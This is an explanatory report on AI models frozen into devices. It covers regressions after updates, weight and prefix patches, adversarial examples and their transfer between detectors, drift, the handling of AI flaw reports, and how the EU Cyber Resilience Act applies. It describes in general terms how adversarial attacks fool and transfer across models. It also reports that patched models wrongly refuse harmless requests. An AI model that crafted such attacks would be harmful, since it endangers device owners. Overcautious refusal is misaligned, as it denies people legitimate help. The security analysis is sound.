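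Measuring how often fielded models receive updates would require records of where each model runs and which version it is. Plale and colleagues say that people often neglect to trace how models are used, at least in scientific research. They are developing Patra, a system that keeps a record for each model and updates it whenever somebody runs the model on a connected device. The record includes the device, the model's speed and the accuracy of its predictions. But Patra covers only the research network it was built for, and any such system would omit devices that never connect to anything. Devices without an update channel are especially likely to be omitted, so a survey of connected devices would make updates look more common than they are.

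The result would also depend on whether the survey counted models or devices. Suppose a company sells ten products, each with its own AI model, and releases new weights for eight of them, but the other two account for 90% of the devices it has sold. The company could truthfully report that it had updated 80% of its models, but at most 10% of its devices would have received new weights. If only a quarter of the owners of those eight products accepted the update, as happened with the pacemakers, the share of devices would fall to 2.5%.

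## How does a flaw in a frozen AI model differ from a flaw in firmware?

A programmer who fixes a firmware flaw can usually point to the lines that caused it. If a router crashes when someone enters a very long password, the programmer adds a length check, and anyone with the source code can read the change. Some flaws are harder to repair, such as the missing root of trust in the Siemens controllers, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that small code changes often fix security flaws.

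When a doorbell's AI model mistakes a shadow for a burglar, the error comes from many weights acting together rather than from a faulty line of code, and the same weights help the model recognise real burglars. To correct the error, the manufacturer usually has to collect and label pictures of shadows, add them to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining can change every weight, so nobody can tell what else the change will affect by reading the differences between the old and new weights.

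### Updates that break correct answers

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so accuracy can rise even when an update introduces many new errors. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical updates that have the same net effect. One breaks one prediction in ten and the other breaks three in ten, so the second must also correct two more in ten than the first.

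Updates to real models also break things that worked. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open-weight language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on a set of 164 programming problems, of which the older models solved 43 to 125, each newer model failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved, a loss of at least 8% in every pair. On a second set of 500 problems, the loss was at least 5.7%.

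Sheng and Lu studied general new releases. A manufacturer that retrained a model to correct one error would probably break less, but it would still have to find out what it had broken. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new answer, that would identify broken answers in advance, but found none that worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they discuss in detail, because it also discarded correct new answers. Many small devices could not do this anyway, since they have no room for two models.

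### Small patches for models

Retraining is a blunt way to correct one error, so researchers have looked for smaller repairs, some of which resemble an ordinary software patch. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) reports an experiment with flaws planted in small networks that make clinical decisions. A language model edited the networks' weights directly and removed all 16 flaws that an audit had detected. The median repair changed three weights, and the largest changed 53.

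Fourteen of the 16 repairs broke no correct decisions in a test of about 420,000 requests. The other two broke 2 and 18 decisions, in each case by escalating a request that did not need it. A search of about 20 million requests per repair then found one broken decision in each of two repairs that had broken none in the first test. A cruder, scripted repair that started with the broken rule also fixed every network, but it broke correct decisions in 6 of 18 networks, with 5,074 broken in the worst case.

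This was a favourable case. The networks were so small that ordinary extra training also repaired them, in 0.6 seconds per run. The researchers evidently also had a rule that gave the right answer to every request, since nobody could label 20 million by hand. A camera maker has no such rule for recognising pedestrians, so it would have to pay people to label pictures and could check only a tiny fraction as many.

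*WARP* (2026) describes a repair that comes with a guarantee, for language models that classify text. The engineer lists the errors to correct and the correct answers to protect. If *W* is the table of weights in one layer and Δ*W* is the change to it, the method looks for the smallest Δ*W* for which

- the model gets every listed error right, and
- the model's answer to every protected example stays the same.

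The method uses a linear approximation of how a weight change affects the output, solves the resulting problem, and repeats. The guarantee covers only the listed examples. As the list of errors grows, the conditions start to conflict, until no change to that one layer can satisfy them all. Low-rank adapters can also make only a limited number of independent corrections.

A third approach leaves the weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) add a short learned prefix to every input to a language model. For a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the prefix contains about 210,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the number of weights. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 420 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, and is about 200 times smaller than a low-rank adapter with similar results. With the prefix, models produced less toxic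 and less gender-biased text and refused more harmful requests, with results close to those of safer models.

A patch of that size could reach a device over a very slow connection. It might even help a model stored in ROM, if the chip can accept the prefix as input. But Arif and colleagues train the prefix to make the flawed model imitate a safer one, so the manufacturer must already have a model without the flaw, even though it doesn't have to send that model to the device.

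Small patches can also do more damage than general tests reveal. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) examined four methods that adjust a language model's internal values while it runs, so that it refuses a harmful request it used to answer. The paper tested each patched model on reworded versions of that request and on ten harmless requests with similar wording or structure. A model's score on a broad exam of general knowledge could stay almost the same while the model wrongly refused many more of the harmless requests. Similarly, a camera maker that patched its model to ignore shadows might see no change in overall accuracy even though the camera now overlooked people in dark coats. To detect the problem, the maker would have to test the model on pictures similar to the ones the patch was meant to correct.

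### Attacks that no update fully stops

Manufacturers know how to fix most firmware flaws, and the hard part is delivering the fix. Some model flaws have no complete fix, so an update channel helps only partly. Adversarial examples are the best-studied case.

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to an input *x*, and let *e* be a small limit. An adversarial example is an altered input *x* + *d* for which

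*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where the size of *d* is at most *e*.

In tests on pictures, *e* is often 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. A person would often not notice the difference.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers include altered pictures in the training data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models trained this way, all published by 2024, with ordinary models. The table gives the average accuracy of the defended models, and the accuracy of the best ordinary model on unaltered pictures.

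| Test | Defended models, unaltered pictures | Defended models, altered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10), changes up to 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| The same photographs, with a limit on the total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100), changes up to 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
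| Larger photographs (ImageNet), changes up to 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The averages include some old and weak defences, but even the most robust model in the first test misclassified 24.7% of altered pictures. It also misclassified 6.4% of unaltered ones, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Part of that gap arises because the best ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the defended models' accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on which of the four tests was used.

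Whether the defence is worth this cost depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the best ordinary model fails on every altered picture. If a share *a* of all pictures are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when

0.936(1 − *a*) + 0.753*a* > 0.995(1 − *a*),

which means that *a* must exceed about 7%. A wildlife camera will never see attacks that often. A camera that controls a locked door might still need the defence at a much lower rate, because one successful attack there matters more than many ordinary mistakes.

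Sinha and colleagues point out that ordinary computing also has flaws without a general fix. Examples include Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, which is too entrenched to replace. In such cases, engineers block the attacks they know about and make others harder to carry out. These flaws are exceptions in ordinary security, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. The problem may be worse for AI that runs on devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on the security of such systems and found that about a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did.

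### Why an attack on one model can work on another

A firmware attack works on every product that contains the same flawed code, but an adversarial example can also work on a model with different weights, made by another company.

A very simple model shows why. Suppose a model multiplies each of a picture's values by a weight, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is high enough. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each of them by a tiny amount, in whichever direction lowers the total, has a large combined effect. Now take a second model whose weights are the same size as the first model's but have the same sign (positive or negative) for only three-quarters of the values. The same altered picture lowers its total by half as much, because a quarter of the changes now raise the total and cancel another quarter. If the signs agreed only half the time, as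 they would by chance, the attack would have no effect.

Real models are far more complicated, but *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports earlier findings that are consistent with this account. Effective alterations tend to align with a model's weights, and they look similar across models of related designs.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested whether pictures altered to fool one detector also fool others. They used 60 models that classify pictures of faces as authentic or AI-manipulated. For each model, they altered 2,000 manipulated pictures to fool it, using two attack methods, and then tested the altered pictures on the other 59. On average, a detector missed 7.2% of the pictures it had caught before they were altered with one method, and 19.5% with the other. With the first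 method, the success rate was about 22 percentage points higher when the attacked detector and the tested detector had the same architecture. With the second, shared pretraining added about 21 points and shared training data about 19.

The averages understate what a well-prepared attacker could do. The success rate rose to 64.5% when Mamede and colleagues picked, for each picture, the most effective attack from any detector that had a different architecture and lacked the target's full training data. This is close to a worst case, because an attacker would not know in advance which attack to use. But anyone who can buy a device with a frozen model can try many attacks on it at home, and whatever works will keep working on every other copy.

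The transfer of attacks between models also makes replacement less useful. A manufacturer that retrains a vulnerable model will probably reuse the architecture and most of the data, and old attacks are most likely to work on the new model when these are shared. A firmware patch that removes a flaw normally stops the attacks that depended on it.

### Errors that grow without an attacker

Flawed firmware in a ROM chip behaves the same way after ten years as it did on the first day. A frozen model's weights also stay the same, but its error rate can rise because of drift. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (Darvishi, 2026) gives mundane examples: a model trained on laboratory recordings can fail after a change in the microphone's sensitivity, the sensor's mounting or the device's case.

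New kinds of input have the same effect. Suppose a road camera's detector misses 2% of the objects it was trained to detect, and then electric scooters appear, of which it misses 40%. If scooters make up a share *q* of all objects, the overall miss rate is

0.02(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q*.

| Share of scooters | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 21.0% |

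When scooters reach 10% of objects, the detector misses nearly three times as many objects as before, and scooters account for about 69% of the misses. Yet it still detects each type of object as well as it did when it left the factory. The exposure formula for home devices counts separate flaws that are either open or closed, so it does not describe an error rate that gradually rises like this.

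To measure drift, researchers train a model on data from one period and test it on data from later ones. *DRIFT* (2026) did this with three detectors of website names generated by malicious software. Each detector was trained on a single year's data and tested on names from that year and every later year up to 2025. Detectors trained on names from 2017 missed a substantial share of those that appeared later. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first, but those rates rose quickly within one or two years. Retraining every year therefore brought only short-lived improvements.

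Website names are an extreme case because criminals change them to avoid detection. Fraud is similar. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods using F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct (1 is perfect). Without retraining, the model's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, but even the best retrained model scored only 0.22 in the last period. Outdated weights seem to explain less than half of the decline, and the later frauds were probably harder for any of these models to detect. A manufacturer that blamed outdated weights for the whole decline would expect too much from an update.

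Some model designs may be better suited than others to devices that nobody can update. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested models on yearbook photographs, product reviews and research papers from different periods. Some of the models used a component that was pretrained on other data and stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained. These models were less accurate at the start than models trained entirely on the task, but their accuracy declined more steadily. A steady decline would help an owner who has to decide years in advance when to replace the device.

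The owner also has to notice the decline, and a camera that misses a scooter keeps no record of the miss. Someone would have to check a sample of its pictures by hand. In 1,000 objects, the road camera would miss about 20 before the scooters arrived and about 58 when they made up 10% of traffic, so a sample of that size would normally reveal the problem. But few owners of cheap devices will label 1,000 pictures, and they may not have a reliable figure for the model's original accuracy to compare against. Darvishi warns that developers who randomly split one long recording into training and test data can overstate a model's accuracy in the field, because the test pieces closely resemble the training pieces.

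### Reporting a model's flaws

A researcher who finds a firmware flaw can usually demonstrate it on one device, and the manufacturer can reproduce it. Model flaws are harder to report because every model makes some mistakes. One picture of a missed pedestrian proves little about a detector whose published miss rate is 2%. The researcher has to show that the model fails more often than it should on some kind of input, which takes many examples and an agreed standard for how often it may fail.

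Companies also differ on which model flaws they want reported. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The next table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some types of AI flaw.

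| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions in the input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting around the model's safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the companies were mostly software firms rather than device makers. Still, researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade, yet the policies mentioned them only five times. None of the study's named categories covers drift.

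Companies most readily accepted reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security flaws. When they excluded a flaw, they most often said that it had no demonstrable impact on security or that the model was behaving as expected. Five companies said that such errors were hard to reproduce. Two excluded flaws because they could not patch them, and Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that some issues "cannot be fixed directly". Being unable to patch a flaw is a poor reason to reject reports about a frozen model, because its owners may have no remedy except protections outside the model, and they cannot choose those without knowing what the model gets wrong.

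Other companies may also not hear about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI fixed it. Google later released models with the same weakness. The ProConOS flaws in industrial controllers spread across manufacturers because they had used the same software. OpenAI and Google, however, had developed their models separately, so a list of components would not have revealed the shared weakness.

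### Are AI flaws a separate kind?

People who work on AI security disagree about whether existing security institutions should handle these flaws. According to Sinha and colleagues, those who want separate arrangements argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They propose new centres to coordinate disclosure of AI flaws, and separate reward programmes with their own rules for researchers. They also fear that adopting computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

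Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, by contrast argue against a separate AI institution. They cite a review of papers on red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. None of the 69 papers on conventional red teams reported an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams reported one, but none reported looking for weaknesses in the software around the model. Real attackers use whichever way in is easiest, whether through the model or the software around it. A separate institution would also have to rebuild from nothing the procedures and trust that computer security has developed over decades.

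They accept that AI flaws often can't be patched, and suggest a way to record them. Security databases already distinguish general types of weakness, such as those in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, from numbered flaws in particular products, such as CVE-2022-38773 in the Siemens controllers. Adversarial examples would be a general type, and a particular way of fooling one company's camera would be a numbered flaw. An owner could then look up the camera and find the flaws in its model listed with those in its firmware.

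In practice, many companies seem inclined to group AI flaws with other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 reward programmes that published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

For devices, the argument for handling model and firmware flaws together is strong where an attacker is involved. Someone who finds that a door camera lets in a stranger may not know whether the model or the firmware is at fault, and should not have to guess which of two institutions to contact. The argument is weaker for drift, such as when a detector begins to miss scooters, because security teams look for intruders and drift involves none. The update duty in US medical device rules, for example, covers security but not a loss of accuracy. Drift looks more like a car part that wears out sooner than expected, which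 is a matter for the people who handle product defects and recalls.

### Where the comparison overstates the danger

Some frozen models will face hardly any of these problems. One example is a small model in a factory pump sensor that detects the sound of worn bearings and turns on a warning light. The sensor has no network connection, it picks up sound only from that pump, and few people would gain anything by fooling it. If the pump and its surroundings stay the same, the model's error rate should too. Never updating it might then be safer, because every new version could break something that worked.

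Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that running a model locally reduces its exposure to attacks over a network and leaves attackers only the device itself to attack. This is an advantage over a model on a public server, which anyone can query. The advantage is smaller for a mass-market product, since an attacker can buy a copy. To fool a particular device in use, an attacker must also get an altered input in front of its sensor, which often means being nearby. One person can't do that to tens of thousands of devices in a day, which is how many Mirai's operators could infect with a list of passwords.

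A firmware flaw can also turn a device to purposes unrelated to its job. Mirai's operators wanted only the cameras' internet connections. An error in the pump sensor's model can make the warning light wrong, but it can't make the sensor attack a website. The harm a frozen model's errors can do therefore depends largely on what the device lets the model control. A language model that can send messages or operate other equipment is much closer to flawed firmware in this respect than a bearing monitor's model is.

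## What does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require, and does it reach frozen AI models?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to assess a product's security before they sell it and to deal with flaws for years afterwards. It covers almost all hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. Before the Act, a company that sold a camera or a factory controller in Europe could largely decide for itself how long to keep fixing the product's flaws.

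The Act became law in December 2024 but takes effect in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, even in products they sold long ago. Most of their other duties begin on December 11, 2027 and cover only products that enter the EU market from that date. That date applies to each unit, so a manufacturer can't keep making an old unpatchable design under the old rules. The US law on medical devices is looser because it lets already authorised device models stay on sale.

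An older product comes under the full Act only if someone substantially modifies it. *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), European Commission staff guidance for manufacturers, gives the example of a smart TV from mid-2027. A bug fix in 2028 would not bring the TV under the full Act, but an update in 2029 that let it control other devices in the home would. Devices that can't accept new software can hardly be modified in this way, so most of those already in homes and factories will stay outside the full Act until their owners discard them.

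### Which products it covers

The Act applies to products whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to another device or a network. The connection can be a cable, a radio link or a software interface, so a product can be covered without ever going online. The European Commission's FAQ gives the example of a sensor wired to a programmable logic controller. The Act doesn't cover a dishwasher or coffee machine whose firmware can't connect to anything. A bearing monitor that only turns on a warning light would therefore be outside the Act, but wiring it to a factory's controller would bring it within scope.

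Whether the Act covers an AI model also depends on where the model runs. If a doorbell can't recognise visitors without its manufacturer's servers, the Act treats the software on those servers as part of the doorbell. The Act does not count stand-alone online services as products, so it probably would not cover Taalas's online test service. It would cover an HC1 card sold to an EU company from December 2027.

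The Act defines software as computer code. Weights are numbers rather than instructions, so it is unclear whether a file of weights offered on its own counts as software. The question hardly matters once the weights are in a device, because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including any hardware that stores data.

A developer that gives away an open-weight model and earns nothing from it probably has no duties under the Act. But a camera maker that builds the model into its product must check the model before including it and deal with its security flaws afterwards, as with any other component. If the component's own support has ended, the manufacturer should find another remedy, such as replacing the component or writing its own patch, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The camera maker therefore remains responsible for the model's security flaws even if the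 model's supplier closes.

### Duties before the sale

A manufacturer must first assess the product's security risks, considering where, how and for how long people will use it. The Act lets the manufacturer choose the method but requires it to keep a written assessment that authorities can ask to see.

The assessment determines which of 13 product properties, listed in Part I of the Act's first annex, apply to the product. For example, the product must have secure default settings, control who gets access, and limit the harm it can do to other networks. A camera with one of the factory-set passwords on Mirai's list would probably not meet any of these three requirements. A product must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it enters the market.

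It must also be possible to address the product's flaws through security updates. Where appropriate, these should install automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers of industrial equipment don't have to provide automatic installation, since an unexpected update could interrupt a plant's operations. Having a technician update a factory sensor by cable could still be acceptable.

For most products, the manufacturer checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. Some products that are more important to security, such as routers, smart locks and security cameras, generally need an outside examination unless the manufacturer follows a recognised standard. So when the maker of an ordinary sensor decides that the device doesn't need an update channel, nobody outside the company has to approve that decision before the sale.

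### Duties after the sale

Part II of the annex covers the handling of flaws. The manufacturer must list the product's components, test its security regularly, and give outsiders a way to report flaws. It must deal with flaws without delay, in proportion to their risk, and distribute security updates free of charge. (It can agree on payment with a business customer for a tailor-made product.)

Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also keep security updates separate from changes to a product's functions. This would be difficult for AI models, because retraining a model to resist an attack can also change its answers to ordinary inputs. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a manufacturer may ship a security fix and a change in behaviour together when the two can't be separated. Its example is a PDF reader that can only be fixed by installing a stricter component, which rejects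 some files the old one would open.

These duties last for the support period, which must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. According to a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, support should be longer for products such as routers and industrial controllers, which people often use for more than five years.

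How much longer support must last is open to argument. According to the European Commission's FAQ, manufacturers may also consider how long competitors support similar products and how long suppliers support the main components, so the support period does not have to match the expected use. For the 15-year device described earlier, ending support after five years means nearly 14 times as much exposure as supporting it throughout. The Commission can set minimum periods for particular types of product if manufacturers' choices prove inadequate.

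Manufacturers must tell buyers, at the time of purchase, the month and year when support ends. Most of the product pages in the FTC's survey did not state this. But shops can sell leftover units after that date. The FAQ gives the example of a manufacturer that puts 10,000 units on the market in January 2028 with support until January 2033, and a distributor that legally sells some of them after support ends.

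Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. Someone who buys a used router in 2040 could therefore install an update from 2032, but the manufacturer would not have to fix anything found since support ended. The Act encourages but does not require manufacturers to consider releasing the source code when support ends. The relevant recital does not mention signing keys or, for AI models, training data, which another company might also need to produce updates.

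A manufacturer that is closing must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Nobody has to take over its updates.

### Reporting and fines

The reporting duty covers flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited, as well as severe security incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting obligations, manufacturers report once, through a shared platform that passes the information to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

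A manufacturer must report exploited flaws in its older products, but that may be its only duty. The Act does not oblige it to write a fix, and the European Commission's FAQ acknowledges that the staff who understood the software may have left and that there may be nobody who can rebuild it.

The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or protective measure becomes available, so if a flaw cannot be fixed and no protective measure exists, the 14 days never begin. In most cases, however, the manufacturer could at least tell owners to disconnect the device, which would probably count as a protective measure.

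A manufacturer that breaks its main duties under the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €600 million. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and how large the company is, and they can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines applies only from December 2027, so a manufacturer that fails to report an exploited flaw before then appears to face no fine under the Act itself.

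### Can a manufacturer sell a product with no update channel?

The Act lists the ability to fix flaws through updates as a product property. Even if a manufacturer could show that this property did not apply to its product, there is a good argument that it would still have to provide for updates, because Part II separately requires manufacturers to have a secure way to distribute them. Recital 54 states that manufacturers should comply with all the duties in Part II throughout the support period, and the European Commission's FAQ gives the same interpretation.

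The opposing argument starts with Article 13(4), which lets a manufacturer justify in writing that a requirement does not apply to its product. Recital 55 explains that a requirement may be incompatible with the nature of a product, and gives the example of one that must follow an old technical standard with outdated security to work with other equipment. The manufacturer should then reduce the remaining risk in another way, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. The FAQ adds that a product property may not apply if there is no risk for it to reduce.

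The duties in Part II are also more flexible than they first appear. Manufacturers must deal with flaws "in relation to the risks", and updates are only one of the possible remedies. The FAQ states that manufacturers do not have to patch every flaw, and gives three examples:

- A flaw in a smart home hub lets attackers take it over remotely and control other devices. The manufacturer may have to provide a patch immediately.
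- A router contains a flawed piece of software that it never runs. The manufacturer may simply record the flaw and remove the software in the next regular release.
- An office printer has a flaw that attackers can use only if they take the printer apart and solder wires to its main circuit board. The manufacturer may record the flaw and advise users.

The printer's manufacturer could do what the FAQ suggests without an update channel, but that doesn't help a manufacturer that can't rule out a flaw like the one in the hub.

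The stricter reading seems right for most products. Article 13(3) requires a manufacturer to explain *whether* the product properties apply, but *how* it will meet the duties in Part II. This wording suggests that the Part II duties always apply. The FAQ also says manufacturers should design products so that they can handle flaws throughout the support period. Leaving out an update channel to save money is a commercial choice, unlike having to follow an old standard.

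The Act probably still allows a narrow exception for some products that can't be patched. One example is a cheap wireless thermometer that transmits the temperature but has no receiver. An attacker could do little to it remotely, and its manufacturer could mail out replacements if somebody found a serious flaw. It would be strange if the Act prohibited this product because it couldn't accept a patch. A manufacturer relying on the exception would have to show that the risk was low and that it had another practical way to deal with a serious flaw.

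No authority has had to settle the question, because the main duties do not apply yet. The FAQ is not binding, and Commission staff state in it that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret EU law authoritatively. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission also published guidance on July 27, 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* mentions an earlier draft. The guidance covers support periods, risk assessments and substantial modifications, among other subjects, according to SKW Schwarz's *European Commission Publishes Guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but it isn't binding either. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) noted that manufacturers would still have to assess each case separately.

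Even if the Act allows a manufacturer to sell an unpatchable product, doing so is a financial risk, because the manufacturer must correct, withdraw from sale or recall any product that does not meet the Act's requirements during the support period. According to the FAQ, recalls for unfixable flaws should be exceptional. They may be necessary when a flaw, particularly in hardware, creates a very significant risk and no other measure is adequate.

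### An alarm sensor with a model in read-only memory

Suppose a company puts 50,000 burglar alarm sensors on the EU market in January 2028. Each one uses an AI model in ROM to recognise the sound of breaking glass and reports by radio to a hub in the home. The company expects people to use the sensors for ten years. In December 2031, a researcher shows that a burglar can make the sensor ignore breaking glass by playing a particular sound.

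The company should have considered such a flaw before the first sale, since its risk assessment had to cover the full ten years. If support matches the expected use, it lasts until January 2038. Even if the company could justify the five-year minimum, support would last until January 2033. Either way, the company has to deal with the flaw. It does not have to report the flaw to the authorities unless there is reliable evidence that burglars have used it.

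The company's options depend on the rest of the system. If the sensor's firmware is in flash memory, an update could make the sensor raise the alarm whenever it detects the researcher's sound. The model would be unchanged, and burglars might find another sound that works, but the update could be an adequate remedy for the known attack. If the sensor can't accept any updates, the company might be able to update the hub to rely more on the home's motion detectors, though this wouldn't protect homes without them.

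If none of this is adequate, the company may have to recall the sensors. At €40 for each replacement, including postage, this would cost €2 million if every owner took part. If using flash memory for the model would have added €1 to the cost of each sensor, or €50,000 in total, then choosing ROM would have saved money on average only if the chance of such a recall was below 2.5%. The Act could therefore discourage unpatchable designs even if it does not prohibit them.

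A recall would not reach everyone. If 60% of owners replaced their sensors, the other 20,000 would keep the flaw and accumulate about 120,000 flaw-years by January 2038. As with Medtronic's insulin pumps, the company could only keep reminding the remaining owners.

If support ended in January 2033 and the researcher found the flaw a year later, the company would no longer have to deal with it, although the sensors would have four years of expected use left. An authority could perhaps still order action under Article 57, which covers products that comply with the Act but pose a significant security risk and endanger people's safety or another public interest.

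### Attacks on AI models

Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined in a separate EU law, the AI Act. When manufacturers assess the security of these products, they should consider adversarial attacks and data poisoning (corrupting the training data so that the model learns to behave wrongly). Under Article 12, a high-risk product also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the requirements in both parts of the Cyber Resilience Act's annex and its declaration shows that it has the necessary level of protection.

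Whether the Act covers AI models in other products depends on its general definition of a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Susceptibility to adversarial examples appears to fit this definition whether or not the product is high-risk. The burglar in the example exploits a weakness in the model to make the alarm fail, just as another burglar might exploit a mistake in the alarm's firmware.

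The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to AI. Adversarial examples have no complete fix, so a strict reading of the ban could prevent the sale of almost any camera that uses AI to recognise people.

The Act avoids this by defining a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. For example, the European Commission's FAQ says a smartphone manufacturer may conclude that a flaw isn't exploitable if an attacker can bypass the phone's security only by physically tampering with it, for instance with a laser. An attack that requires control over each pixel of a picture may likewise be impractical against a camera on a wall. But if a stranger can open a smart lock by holding a printed pattern in front of its camera, the flaw is exploitable, and a manufacturer that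 knows about it should not sell the lock in that condition.

If someone discovers the pattern after the sale, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk even if it can't change the weights. It could use a firmware update to require a code as well as a face, or replace the locks. The Act therefore reaches frozen models, but a manufacturer can comply without correcting the model's error.

### Drift

When drift makes a road camera miss electric scooters, the drift probably isn't a vulnerability under the Act, because no one is exploiting a weakness. The manufacturer could meet all its duties under the Act by keeping the firmware secure and patching it promptly, even if the camera missed more scooters every year.

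The conclusion that drift is not a vulnerability under the Act is not completely certain. The Act takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier EU regulation, and if that term includes accidental events, it is easier to count drift as a vulnerability. But something still has to "exploit" the flaw, and the definition of an exploitable vulnerability refers to an adversary. Article 12 also leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements untouched, which suggests that lawmakers saw accuracy as separate from security.

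Drift can become a security problem if someone exploits it. Suppose a security camera's model was trained before a new style of hooded coat became popular, and now often fails to recognise people wearing one. At first this is only a loss of accuracy. Once burglars start wearing the coats to avoid detection, it fits the definition of a vulnerability, even though the model's weights and error rate have not changed. A manufacturer that waited for evidence of this would act too late, since the definition requires only that a threat *can* exploit the weakness. For any product meant to detect intruders, it would be safer to treat drift as a security matter from the start.

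A manufacturer may also send out retrained weights voluntarily. Weights that only restore the model's accuracy probably don't count as a substantial modification, because the product's purpose stays the same. But an update that increases the security risk can count as one, so the manufacturer would have to check that the new weights had not made the product easier to attack. Product Compliance Institute says the Commission may later publish guidance on how the Act and the AI Act fit together.

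### What the exclusions leave uncovered

The Act excludes several kinds of product even though they connect to other devices. The table shows how these exclusions would affect some products with frozen models.

| Product | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump, or scanner that looks for tumours | No | EU medical device rules apply |
| Pedestrian detector in a new car | No | EU vehicle approval rules apply |
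| Certified aircraft equipment | No | EU aviation rules apply |
| Navigation equipment covered by EU marine rules | No | The marine rules apply |
| Leisure drone | Probably | Most do not need aviation certification |
| Drone sold to both farmers and armies | Yes, unless the maker modifies it exclusively for defence | It also has a civilian use |
| Drone made exclusively for an army | No | Defence exclusion |
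| Toy that can't connect to anything | No | No data connection |
| Security camera placed on the market in 2026 | Reporting duties only | It entered the market before December 11, 2027 |

Most of the excluded civilian products, including medical devices, have their own security rules. The exclusions depend on the product rather than the technology, so the same image model could come under the Act in a shop's security camera and under vehicle rules in a car.

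The Act excludes spare parts that replace identical components and follow the same specifications. A manufacturer could therefore replace a ROM chip containing a flawed model with a new chip containing the same weights, without the new chip having to meet the Act's requirements. A chip with corrected weights, however, would arguably not be identical, so the manufacturer might have to show that the chip complies with the Act before selling it.

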